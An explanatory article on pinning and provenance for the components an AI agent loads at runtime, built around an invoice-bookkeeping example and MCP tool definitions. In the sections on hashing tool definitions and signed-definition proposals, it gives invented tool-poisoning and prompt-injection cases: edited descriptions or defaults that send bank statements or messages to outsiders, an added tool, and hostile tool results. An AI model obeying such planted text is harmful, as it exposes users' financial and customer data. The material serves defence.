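# Pinning and provenance for the components an AI agent depends on at runtime

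## What an agent loads at runtime and how ordinary software is secured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions. The agent reads a file, calls an outside service or runs a command, then uses the result to choose its next action. Much of what influences those choices comes from people other than the agent's developer. A component is anything an agent loads or calls that can change what it does: a tool, a code package, written instructions, the model itself, or retrieved text.

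In ordinary software, a pin records the exact version of a component that a program may use. Provenance is a checkable record of where a component came from and how its makers produced it. Both came into use with programs whose developers could list every component before shipping. But agents often rely on dynamic discovery, finding and using components mid-run that nobody listed in advance.

### One task and what it depends on

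Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to read last month's PDF invoices from suppliers, convert the amounts to euros and enter them in the firm's accounting system. The example is invented, but each part works as it does in current products. To complete the task, the agent depends on seven things.

| Component | When its content becomes known | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Before the run, at least by name | The provider, if it hosts the model; only the firm, if the firm keeps its own copy |
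| Tool definitions from the accounting server | At the start, and again whenever the list changes | The server's operator |
| The accounting server's code | Before the run if it sits on the laptop; never, if it runs elsewhere | The publisher of the code, or the operator |
| A skill for handling PDFs | Name and description at the start, instructions mid-task | The skill's author, and anyone who can write to its folder |
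| The plugin that delivered the skill | Before the run | The plugin's author and the marketplace's owner |
| A PDF library that the agent installs | Mid-task | Its maintainers, and those of every package it needs |
| A web page of exchange rates | Mid-task | The site's owner, sometimes its visitors |

The firm chose the model weeks earlier. If it downloaded the weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, it has a copy whose bytes are fixed. If it calls a hosted model over the internet, it knows the model only by name and has to trust the provider about which model runs under that name.

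The agent reaches the accounting system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents find and call tools on servers. In July 2026 the project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. When the run starts, the agent's client software sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with tool definitions, each containing a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. The client passes these to the model, which decides from the description whether a tool suits the job. If one does, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments, the server does the work, and the model receives the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the standard that governs this exchange, describes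 tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. However, the page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

A server may add or drop tools over time, and may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. It can send a notification when its list changes, after which the client asks for the list again. Each reply also includes a lifetime, which is how long clients may reuse a stored copy. The sample reply in the standard sets it at 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, so several copies could expire during a long bookkeeping job.

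A tool definition also only describes code, which the client may never see. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that MCP servers declare the types of their inputs and outputs but not the powers they need, so a server that offers to search files may also run arbitrary commands. If the accounting server runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, somebody could inspect its code, but if it runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor can replace the code between two calls without changing the definition.

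To handle the invoices, the agent needs a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that it loads for a kind of task. The folder's main file is named `SKILL.md`. The *Specification* for Agent Skills, an open format that several products share, sets out three stages of loading. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Once it decides that a skill applies, it reads the whole `SKILL.md`. It loads other files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives a PDF skill as an example. The main file points to a second file on filling in forms, which the agent opens only if it has a form to fill, and to a Python script that extracts form fields, which the agent can run without reading it.

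So the model reads most of the skill mid-task. Unlike a component discovered during the run, though, an installed skill is already on disk, and somebody could check every byte of it beforehand. The format requires only a name and a description. A version number is optional metadata.

The bookkeeper's skill came in a plugin, an installable bundle of skills, scripts and tool-server settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, installing a plugin can add skills, MCP servers, extra agents and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. It also installs any other plugins that the first one declares as dependencies. Plugins usually come from a marketplace, a hosted file that lists plugins and where to fetch them. According to Anthropic, the source can be a git repository, a zip file, a package from a public registry, or a directory that a command produces on the user's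 own machine.

By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not from third-party ones. A running session keeps the versions it has already loaded, and the next session picks up the new ones. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that when a plugin's author sets a version number, users receive an update only when the author changes that number. The documentation calls such a plugin "pinned", but it is pinned to a label that the author controls.

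Anthropic advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly before use. An audit covers only the files as they were at the time. A post-approval change, also called a "rug pull" in the security literature, is a change to a component after a person or a scanner has approved it. Such a change is possible for every row of the table.

Two of the components were not on the laptop when the task began. Partway through the invoices, the agent finds that the skill's script needs a PDF library and installs one, along with the other packages that library needs. The skill's author did not have to declare the library. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that skills lack a standard way to declare dependencies, so the evidence is scattered across the header, the prose instructions and the install commands inside scripts. The agent then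 searches for exchange rates, picks a page from the results and reads it. The bookkeeper wants today's rates, so nobody could sensibly have fixed the bytes of that page in advance.

### Ranges, pins and lockfiles

Ordinary software also depends on other people's components, but fewer of them are chosen at runtime. A developer writing a web application in JavaScript might use forty packages by other people, each of which uses more. The developer lists the direct dependencies in a file, usually with version ranges. The range `^1.4.0` accepts any release from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Ranges allow bug fixes to be installed automatically, but they also allow in malicious code if an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes it as version 1.4.1.

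An exact pin, such as `1.4.0`, closes that route for one package but not for its dependencies, which have version ranges of their own. A lockfile pins the whole set, including the dependencies of dependencies. npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, writes one automatically. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the file describes the exact tree of packages that an installation produced, so that later installations can produce an identical tree even if newer versions have been released. Each entry gives the package's version, the address it came from and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package's bytes that changes if they change. In the manual's example, project A needs package B at version 0.0.1, recorded with its address and hash, and B needs C, which comes from a git repository at a named commit.

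On the next installation, the package manager downloads B, computes its hash and compares it with the entry. If they differ, the installation fails. This guards against substitution, in which somebody who controls the registry, or a copy of it, serves different bytes under an old and trusted version number. However, the first hash usually comes from the first download. This is trust on first use, which means accepting what is seen at first contact and raising an alarm only if it later changes.

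npm also creates or updates the lockfile whenever somebody runs the ordinary install command. An agent that adds a package in the middle of a task will therefore leave an accurate record of what it fetched. The record did not restrain the choice, because it did not exist until the choice was over. This matters more than it might seem, since packages can carry scripts that run during installation. npm's lockfile has a field that flags them.

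### Signatures and signed updates

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved particular bytes. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Signatures were meant to stop forgery by people who can alter files in transit or on a download server but lack the private key. Unlike a hash in a lockfile, a signature can be used to verify a version released after the user first decided whom to trust.

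TUF (The Update Framework) is designed to stop attacks that plain signatures don't prevent. Its development began in late 2009, building on work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF's *Security* page lists the attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old release with a valid signature but a known vulnerability. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the files the client already has, so the client never receives a fix. A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current at the same time. An attacker can also compromise a system that relies on a single key by stealing that key.

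TUF signs lists of files and splits the signing among four roles. The root role specifies which keys the other roles may use. The targets role signs the list of files, with their hashes and sizes. The snapshot role signs a record of the current version of each list, which stops an attacker from combining lists from different times. The timestamp role, an automated process, regularly signs a statement of the latest snapshot, so a client can tell when someone is sending it outdated information. A role can require signatures from several keys, and the root keys should stay offline. The client starts with trusted root keys for each repository it uses. It has none for a repository it has never used, and TUF's specification lists the secure installation of arbitrary new software as a non-goal.

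Keeping private keys safe for years is hard, especially for volunteers. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-lived keys. The publisher's software creates a new key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, along with proof of identity, such as control of an email address or an automated build job. The authority checks the proof and issues a certificate linking the key to the identity. According to *Fulcio*, Sigstore's page on the authority, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes. The software signs the package, deletes the private key, and records the package's hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log that can be added to but not edited. Because the private key is deleted, it can't be stolen later. An attacker who takes over the publisher's identity can still sign packages, but must record the signatures in the log, which the real owner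 can monitor.

### Build records, inventories and rebuilds

A signature covers the finished package but carries no information about how the source code, which people can read, became the compiled file, which they mostly cannot. An attacker who gets into the build server can insert code during the build, and the publisher will then sign the package without knowing about the change.

in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made, addresses this with a chain of records. The project's owner signs a plan that names each step, such as tagging the source, compiling and packaging, and says who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs a statement of the hashes that went in and the hashes that came out. A user can then check that the output of each step is the input of the next, and tampering between them shows up as a break in the chain.

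SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades evidence of this kind. Bhardwaj describes four levels, as in the early drafts, but version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a provenance record of what built the package and from which inputs. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs that record, so a developer cannot write it by hand. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

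A reproducible build produces identical bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same source. Independent people can therefore rebuild a package and compare hashes. If a compromised build server altered the official copy, its hash will not match theirs. Making a build reproducible takes work, because compilers and packaging tools often embed dates, file paths and other details that vary between builds.

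A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a product. It doesn't block anything, but when someone announces a vulnerability in a small library, it helps thousands of organisations find out whether they run that library, even if it is four layers down inside a product they bought. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Jia and colleagues describe SBOM generators as reading package manifests, lockfiles and build metadata, so the inventory is roughly as good as those declarations.

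### A malicious release with a valid signature

All these defences assume that the publisher is not the source of the danger. That assumption failed publicly in March 2024 with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Many other programs use its library, liblzma. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins over ssh, the standard way to reach a remote Linux machine, were using too much processor time on some test installations. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund traced the slowdown to a backdoor that somebody had planted in xz itself, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

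Most of the backdoor's code sat in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and compile. During a build, that line ran a hidden script, which checked that it was inside a Debian or RPM package build on the right kind of processor and then altered the library. The ssh server does not use liblzma directly, but several distributions had patched it to work with another system component that does, which let the backdoor reach the function that checks login keys. When the warning went out, Freund had not finished the analysis but thought the code likely gave an attacker some form of access before authentication. By then, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had mostly reached only pre-release distributions.

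The releases were genuine. The next day the security researcher Solar Designer (2024) copied to the same mailing list a statement by Lasse Collin, the project's longtime maintainer, saying that a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan had created and signed both archives. Freund had thought a break-in to the committer's system was the less likely explanation, because the committer had been discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

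The signature on 5.6.1 was valid, so checking it would not have exposed the backdoor. A lockfile that still named an older release would have kept the backdoor out, but installing from one that a developer had just refreshed would have put it on every machine. A rebuild from the release archive could have reproduced the malicious library byte for byte, whereas comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. An SBOM would not have helped before Freund's message, but it would then have been very useful for finding affected systems.

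That last point depends on the distributions having known what they shipped. They had chosen xz, recorded its version and compiled it before any user ran it. The bookkeeper's agent had no entry for the PDF library or the exchange-rate page until it was already using them. Lockfiles and SBOMs are lists, while a signature or build record belongs to a single file, and software can check it whenever the file arrives, provided it already knows whose signature to expect. An agent that assembles its parts as it works can't have a complete list before it starts, so the question is which of these practices need one.

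## What pins, signatures, inventories and rebuilds can prove

Lockfiles and signature checks don't show that a component is safe to use, even where they are available to an agent. Their definitions mostly determine what they do show and what else must be true before they protect anyone.

### What each check establishes

NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash algorithm secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same one. With a secure algorithm, a downloaded file that matches the hash in a lockfile is almost certainly the file whose hash was recorded. The second condition also protects against publishers, who could otherwise prepare a harmless package and a malicious one with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review and ship the other. But a match doesn't show who recorded the hash or whether they opened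 the file.

A signature adds an identity, which Sigstore's short-lived keys tie to a login. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer authenticated under a particular identity at a particular time. It does not guarantee that the signer should have been able to log in, that they should have signed that file, or that the file is "good".

PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, gives a similar warning about attestations, which are signed statements of where a package came from. In the example in its *Security model and considerations*, an attestation proves that version 4.0.0 of `sampleproject` came unmodified from the repository `pypa/sampleproject`, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that repository.

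The client also needs a rule about which signers may sign which packages. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent asks for a PDF library and receives a different package with a valid signature. TUF calls this attack "wrong software installation". A rule linking package names to signers would prevent it, but an agent that discovers a package mid-run has no such rule unless someone added one for that name in advance.

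An SBOM lists only the dependencies its generator detects, and different generators can produce very different lists for the same project. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared SBOMs from three widely used generators with fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. On the JavaScript projects, Syft listed an average of 43.78% of the packages and Trivy 32.71%, while cdxgen listed at least 98.72%. The baseline counted every type of dependency, including those that only developers need, so the low figures partly reflect different definitions of what belongs in an inventory. Without lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, while cdxgen avoided this for JavaScript by running an installation itself. The study excluded dependencies resolved at runtime, which matter most for an agent.

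CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners abroad, calls for every SBOM to record when in the software's life it was generated, such as before or after the build. An SBOM author without access to a component's file should mark its hash as unknown. CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed, but the guidance does not cover how to check that the list is complete. It also permits leaving out files that are not code, which could include the `SKILL.md` that an agent follows. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) compares the files in a deployed system with those its SBOM accounts for. It cites measurements showing that many popular images (ready-to-run bundles of software) contain manually installed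 programs that common SBOM generators overlook.

A rebuild connects a product to its source if people repeat the build in the same environment and with the same instructions, as Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* specifies. The software's authors or distributors define what counts as the source, so a rebuild of xz from its release archive could have matched. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* also separates builds that somebody could reproduce from "verified" ones that an independent party has reproduced, and only the verified ones give a user evidence.

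### Five conditions for protection

What the user wants is for the component that is about to act to behave in a way that somebody competent judged acceptable. Suppose a reviewer examined a tool in March and an agent uses it in June. The reviewer's verdict still applies in June if five conditions hold:

1. The client knows the component before using it. Otherwise it has no record to compare with.
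2. The client holds the component's bytes, since it cannot hash something it cannot read.
3. The client uses the same bytes that it checked.
4. The same bytes give the same behaviour.
5. Somebody competent reviewed those bytes.

A pin only shows whether a component's bytes in June match its bytes in March. A harmful component can still pass this check. For example, a program might hash a file and then reopen it after somebody has replaced it. Identical bytes can also behave differently in different environments. The xz backdoor's hidden script went ahead only in certain package builds, so a reviewer who tried it anywhere else would have seen nothing wrong.

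With a signature, the client needs to know the signer in advance but not the component. The user then relies on the signer's judgement about every later release. An SBOM relies on somebody later reviewing the component and announcing a flaw. A rebuild makes a review more useful because people can connect the source they read to the compiled file.

The table tests six kinds of component against the conditions.

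| Component | Client knows it beforehand | Client holds the bytes | Client uses what it checked | Same bytes, same behaviour | Competent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on the user's machine | Yes, with a lockfile | Yes | Yes, if nobody can replace the file after the check | Mostly, unless it fetches code or data | Feasible |
| Remote tool | Definition only | Definition only | Definition only | No, the operator can change the code | Definition only |
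| Skill | Yes, if installed before the run | Yes | Yes, if the hash covers the whole folder | Partly, because a model interprets the text | Feasible |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody can replace the file after the check | Mostly | Only by testing |
| Hosted model | By name | No | No | The client cannot tell | Only by testing |
| Retrieved text | Rarely | Once it arrives | Yes, if the model reads the copy that the client checked | Partly, because a model interprets the text | Rarely |

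A tool on the user's machine is the component most like ordinary software, and most of its failures are the same. If the tool downloads a settings file each time it runs, that file is another component and needs its own pin. If the command that starts the tool doesn't specify a version, the package manager may install a newer release the next time the tool starts.

With a remote tool, the client has only a description of the program. The server could also send a hash of its code, but without special hardware that measures the running program, the client would have to trust the operator that the hash matches the code being run.

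A skill is fairly easy to pin and review because people can read the whole folder, but it is harder to predict what a model will do with it. For example, "Send the finished file to the address on the invoice" is a reasonable instruction unless an attacker wrote the invoice. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) argue in *Agent Skill Security* that supply-chain checks can verify a skill's structural integrity but cannot show how a model will interpret its wording. Review still helps, since a reviewer could notice that this instruction relies too heavily on the invoice, but the reviewer has to imagine the situations in which a model might read it.

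A hash fixes a file of downloaded weights completely, though the model's replies may still vary somewhat from run to run. But no reviewer can read billions of numbers and work out how the model will behave on every input. Testers can try only a sample of inputs, so pinning the file also preserves whatever they missed. With a hosted model, the client has no file to pin, and past tests apply only to the model the provider was running at the time.

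The client can hash an exchange-rate page when it arrives, which helps to establish later what the agent read. A pin would reject each day's new rates, but a signature would still work because the site can sign each update. If visitors can post comments on the page, the site would sign those too.

The four practices therefore establish different things for different components:

| Component | Matching pin | Valid signature | SBOM | Matching rebuild |
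|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on the user's machine | Same package as recorded | Who approved the package | The dependencies its generator saw | Package corresponds to its source |
| Remote tool | Same definition | Who approved the definition | The operator's list, which the client cannot compare with the server | Nothing about the running server |
| Skill | Same folder | Who approved the folder | Packages that the generator found, perhaps without the instructions | Nothing for the text, which is its own source |
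| Downloaded weights | Same file | Who released the file | The model's name and version | Possible only by repeating the training |
| Hosted model | Same name | Who sent the reply, if the provider signs it | The name the provider gives | Nothing about the running model |
| Retrieved text | Same text as an earlier copy | Who published the text | Nothing, unless the client logs what it reads | Nothing to rebuild |

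### Hashing a tool definition

Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting server also offers a tool for sending payment reminders, with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email. Follow the style guide at /help/email.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"},
      "bcc": {"type": "string", "default": ""}
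    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The definition is in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Tomorrow the server might send the same fields in another order or with different spacing, and the hash of the raw text would change even though the definition had not. The client therefore needs to put the definition into a canonical form first, meaning a single agreed way of writing it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON. The client removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, including nested objects, and writes numbers and text in a fixed way. It leaves the order of lists alone. The result is a single line:

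```json
{"description":"Send an email. Follow the style guide at /help/email.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"bcc":{"default":"","type":"string"},"body":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["to","body"],"type":"object"},"name":"send_email"}
```

The client encodes this line as bytes, computes a hash with an algorithm such as SHA-256 and stores the result as the pin. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the client computes the hash again and compares it with the pin.

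Now suppose the operator, or somebody who has broken into the server, adds a sentence to the description telling the model to attach the latest bank statement. The line changes and the hash no longer matches. The same happens if the attacker changes only the default for `bcc`, the blind-copy field, to an outside address. A person who approves tools by their names and descriptions could easily miss that edit, but the model may still pick it up. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the model also reads the schema, including any descriptions nested inside it, and that the protocol does not restrict what those descriptions contain. A pin that covered only the top-level description would leave the schema unprotected.

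The client can detect an added tool only if it has pinned the whole tool list, for instance by storing a hash for each tool name and rejecting any name it has not recorded. The attacker could leave `send_email` unchanged and add `check_recipient`, using its description to instruct the model to pass it the full text of every message before sending. The hash of `send_email` would still match.

Some details of the canonical form affect security. Rundgren and colleagues forbid two fields with the same name in one object. Otherwise, the checking program might keep the first `description` while the agent's client keeps the last, and the hash would cover text that the model never reads. They also require programs to leave Unicode text unchanged, so replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one changes the hash. The scheme can also produce false alarms, because writing `["body","to"]`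 instead of `["to","body"]` changes the hash even though both versions require the same two fields.

Three other changes leave the pin intact:

- The operator installs new server code that sends a copy of every message elsewhere. The client never held the code, and the definition is the same as before.
- Somebody rewrites the style guide at `/help/email`. The pin covers the link but not the page behind it, so a model that follows the link will read whatever is there now.
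- The tool sends the reminder and returns a result saying that delivery failed and that the agent should resend the whole customer list to another address. This text did not exist when the client checked the definition.

The client could pin the style guide separately if the guide rarely changes. The other two changes need a different kind of protection, one that limits what the server receives and what the agent may do with a result. This protection is related to the confinement that Bhardwaj proves for skills.

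DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes working software that pins the tools, prompts and resources advertised by MCP servers in a lockfile. Toolprint hashes each definition, and if one changes, an automated check fails and developers see the difference in a code review. It calls only `tools/list` and never runs a tool, so it cannot detect new server code or a hostile result. DataStax checks external servers once a week and whenever its own code changes. Between checks, an agent could read a definition that toolprint hasn't checked, unless the agent's own client also compares hashes.

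When an alarm turns out to come from a deliberate change, a developer runs one command to record the new hashes. Somebody has to read the new definition first, or the lockfile will just record whatever the server last sent.

### The first time a client sees a component

If nobody has reviewed the definition of `send_email`, the client can only pin the first one it receives, which is trust on first use. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust rests on a server's address or its location on disk.

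The developers of Go, Google's programming language, described the same weakness in their file of hashes, `go.sum`. The file protects later downloads of a dependency, but the `go` command blindly trusted the download that first added or updated it. They compared this to SSH, which remembers a server's key after the first connection. They considered this better than trusting the server every time, but noted that programmers download new versions of packages far more often than they connect to unfamiliar SSH servers.

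Agents make the problem worse. If an agent finds a new tool for each job, nearly every use is a first use, and the client rarely has an earlier hash to compare. The same can happen with an agent that always uses the same tool, if each job starts on a fresh temporary machine and nobody keeps the lockfile from the previous job.

Go uses a shared database of hashes to detect when a malicious intermediary serves altered code to a single victim, because that code's hash differs from the one everyone else gets. Without the database, the victim's `go.sum` would just record the altered code's hash. A similar database of tool definitions could expose a server that sends one firm different definitions, although some differences would be innocent, since MCP servers may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. It would not expose a server that had sent everyone the same malicious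 definition from the start.

A client can also apply trust on first use to a publisher. In PyPI's example, a user trusts `pypa/sampleproject` because it was the first identity seen for that package. The user's software can then automatically detect if a later release is attested by a different identity or has no attestation. New releases signed by the original publisher trigger no warning, whether they contain fixes or malicious code.

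### Old versions and hidden updates

A pin blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. If version 1.4.0 of the PDF library has a flaw that its maintainers fix in 1.4.1, an agent with an exact pin will keep installing the flawed version until somebody changes the pin. A freeze attack also leaves a client out of date, but the owner of a pinned client chose to fix the version and, with good tools, will learn that a security fix is available.

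Accepting anything the right publisher signed solves that problem but allows rollback attacks, which Badhe and Tiwari list among the threats to skills. In a rollback attack, the attacker replaces a patched skill with an older, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid. The signature doesn't show that the publisher has since fixed the skill. An exact pin on the patched version would catch the swap because the older files have a different hash.

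TUF handles rollback and freeze attacks separately. To prevent rollback, the client stores the version numbers of the signed records it last accepted and rejects any record with a lower number. It also rejects a snapshot that omits a list of files included in the previous snapshot. To detect freezing, TUF gives every signed record an expiry date, on the principle that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." If the newest record the client can obtain had expired by the time the update began, the client stops and reports a possible freeze attack. The attacker can still block the update, but the client will detect the problem once the record expires.

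An attacker who controls the signing keys can exploit version counters with a fast-forward attack, issuing records with enormously high version numbers. The client then rejects genuine updates because their lower numbers make them look old. To recover, the repository's owners replace the compromised keys. When the client receives the new keys, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot records and accepts normal version numbers again.

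The `send_email` definition has neither a version number nor a signed expiry date, so if last month's wording reappears, the client has no way to distinguish an operator withdrawing a bad edit from an attacker restoring a vulnerable definition. The lifetime on a `tools/list` reply limits how long the client may reuse its copy, but the server can answer the next request with the same outdated list. The operator can also fix a flaw in the server's code for every customer at once, and could later reintroduce the flaw without changing the definition's hash.

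## What the published specifications and products check

An MCP client can pin the definition of `send_email` without help from the server, since it needs only the text it receives and a place to store the hash. Few users will write that code themselves, so most depend on what the standard requires of every client and what their own product does beyond that.

### Tool lists in the July 2026 revision

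The current version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, removed sessions, which let a server remember a client from one request to the next. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) uses a database server to show how sessions affected tool lists. Under the old rules, the server could offer `connect_database` first and add `query` and `list_tables` after the model called it. A client that pinned the first list would have raised a false alarm when the new tools appeared, and anyone who reviewed that list before the run would have missed the tools that read the data.

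A server's tool list may no longer vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. The database server now has to offer all three tools from the start, and `query` takes an identifier that `connect_database` returns, so a reviewer can read every definition in advance. At any given moment, two agents with the same permissions should receive the same list, so a firm can keep one set of pins for each server and permission level. Sessions would have been a poor basis for pins because clients handled them differently. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one until the program closed.

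That inconsistency was one of Alexander's reasons for removing sessions, since servers couldn't rely on them to store things such as a shopping cart. Another was that an agent that started twenty helper agents had to fetch every server's list again for each helper, because the lists might have differed. Lists can still change when the operator deploys a new version or a user's plan or permissions change.

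The revision also recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order. This helps a client that hashes the whole list, because reordering the tools would change the hash even if no tool had changed. But servers may not follow the recommendation, so it's safer for the client to sort the tools by name before hashing the list, or to hash each tool separately.

Servers must now give each list a lifetime, which Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes as a "freshness hint". The operator may change the tools before the lifetime ends, and the client may keep using an expired copy if the server doesn't respond. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed lifetimes to reduce repeated requests and to spare simple servers the work of sending notifications. Lifetimes are also useful for pinning because they indicate when the client should next compare the list with its pins. While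 the client keeps using a copy it has checked, new wording cannot reach the model. A long lifetime therefore delays updates, including fixes.

Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own lifetime, and the standard doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with one another. To compare a complete list, the client has to start again from the first page. A server can also mark its list as public, which lets a gateway between server and client store one copy and serve it to many users. Tool definitions aren't signed, so the client can't tell whether the gateway altered them.

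Every server must answer a `server/discover` request with the protocol versions it supports, its capabilities and its identity. Clients can use this to learn what they are connecting to before they ask for any tools. However, the server reports its own identity, and according to Model Context Protocol, server names may not be unique. Clients should therefore tie a pin to the server's address.

### What the standard requires after a change

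The Model Context Protocol revision doesn't require a hash, a signature or fresh approval when a tool definition changes. *Key Changes* lists no such rule, and neither do the pages on tools and caching. A client that fetches a changed tool list and passes the new definitions straight to the model still complies with the standard.

The standard recommends that clients show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These prompts cover individual calls, so a bookkeeper asked to approve an email to a supplier can check the recipient and the text but won't learn that the tool's description changed overnight.

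The new `x-mcp-header` field makes a client copy a tool argument into a header of the web request, where load balancers and proxies can read it without opening the request's body. Clients that connect over the web must reject a tool definition if the field breaks formatting rules, for example with a header name containing a line break, but they don't have to check whether the argument is sensitive. Someone who took over the accounting server could add the field to the `body` argument of `send_email`, and the text of every payment reminder would appear in a header. A pin on the whole schema would catch this edit, even though the wording the user sees would stay the same.

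Schemas can now refer to definitions held elsewhere, so an operator could in principle rewrite the document a pinned schema refers to without changing the pinned text. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the release candidate in May, closed this gap by stating that software must not automatically follow references to outside addresses.

For servers on the user's own machine, the main requirement is consent before the first run. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that let people add a local server with one click to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. The page has no section on definitions that change later. The project's developer kits also don't protect the client from a local server that becomes malicious. According to the project's *Security Policy*, such a server can already run any code because the user has started it, so firms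 that want isolation have to provide it themselves.

The maintainers know that the standard has no rule for changed definitions. Shen and colleagues described the problem in March 2026 and recommended storing hashes of approved definitions and keeping a permanent log of changes. In June, the project set up a security group. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* lists the group's topics, which include what a change notice should mean after somebody has approved a server and whether supply-chain checks belong in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard. Both questions were open when the charter appeared, and nobody was leading work on either.

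### Proposals for signed definitions

A proposal numbered SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. As of 1 May 2026, the maintainers had not merged it into the standard, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026). The developers of Hangar, a product that sits between agents and MCP servers, decided to support the proposal anyway. A hash from the server adds little protection by itself, since an attacker who can rewrite a tool's definition can also publish a matching hash. Hangar's design therefore requires an administrator to approve each hash. The developers considered pinning the first hash seen instead, but rejected this as a security risk.

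*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that tool providers sign their tool definitions. The signed text would include the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and any change would require a new version with a new signature.

When an ETDI client receives a tool definition, it first checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if it doesn't match. It then looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, or if the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks the user to approve the tool. If the version is the same, it compares the hash with the approved one. If the hashes differ, it warns the user of possible tampering and asks for approval again. After approval, the client stores the version, hash and permissions for next time.

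This would catch the extra sentence about bank statements in `send_email`. An attacker who controlled the server but not the signing key couldn't sign the new text, and a provider who signed it under a new version number would trigger a prompt. The check might not stop a rollback. In the published outline, a client that receives a version lower than the approved one logs a warning, and whether it continues is left to policy. As written, the client then continues and stores the older version as the approved one, so a real client would need a stricter rule.

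Changes to the server's code are even harder to detect. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider rewrites it to search the user's documents for financial information and upload them, while still calling it version 1.0. They propose including in the signed definition a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. But new code can copy documents elsewhere while accepting the same requests and returning the same replies, so the hash can miss the attack in their own example.

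Bhatt and colleagues also suggest a policy engine that checks each call against written rules, which could stop the wallpaper tool from opening a document. The engine works only if every access goes through it, and they say somebody would have to certify or audit the servers and clients involved. The other difficulties they list are key management, delays and designing approval prompts that people understand. They have published demonstration code, but they base their security analysis on reasoning about the design.

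A later proposal, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), describes a small signed file about the server rather than its tools. The operator publishes the file at a fixed address on the server. The file names the server and its publisher and gives the level of sensitive data that the server may handle. Before the first tool call, the client checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key is authorized for that level, and that the signature is valid. If the file lists particular hosts, the client also checks that it is connected to one of them.

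The client separately keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. In Metere's example, an agent may use Gmail's server to search messages and write drafts, but the client refuses a request to delete everything even if the server offers a tool for it. The same rule would block `check_recipient`, the tool that an attacker added to the accounting server earlier. Metere says the scheme does not stop an admitted server from doing harm through its permitted tools, and treats a schema that changes after admission as a related but separate problem. Metere leaves expiry and withdrawal of individual signed files to future work. The scheme runs in Metere's product, Enclawed, and was a draft proposal on the MCP security group's list in June.

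### What registry entries, agent cards and lockfiles record

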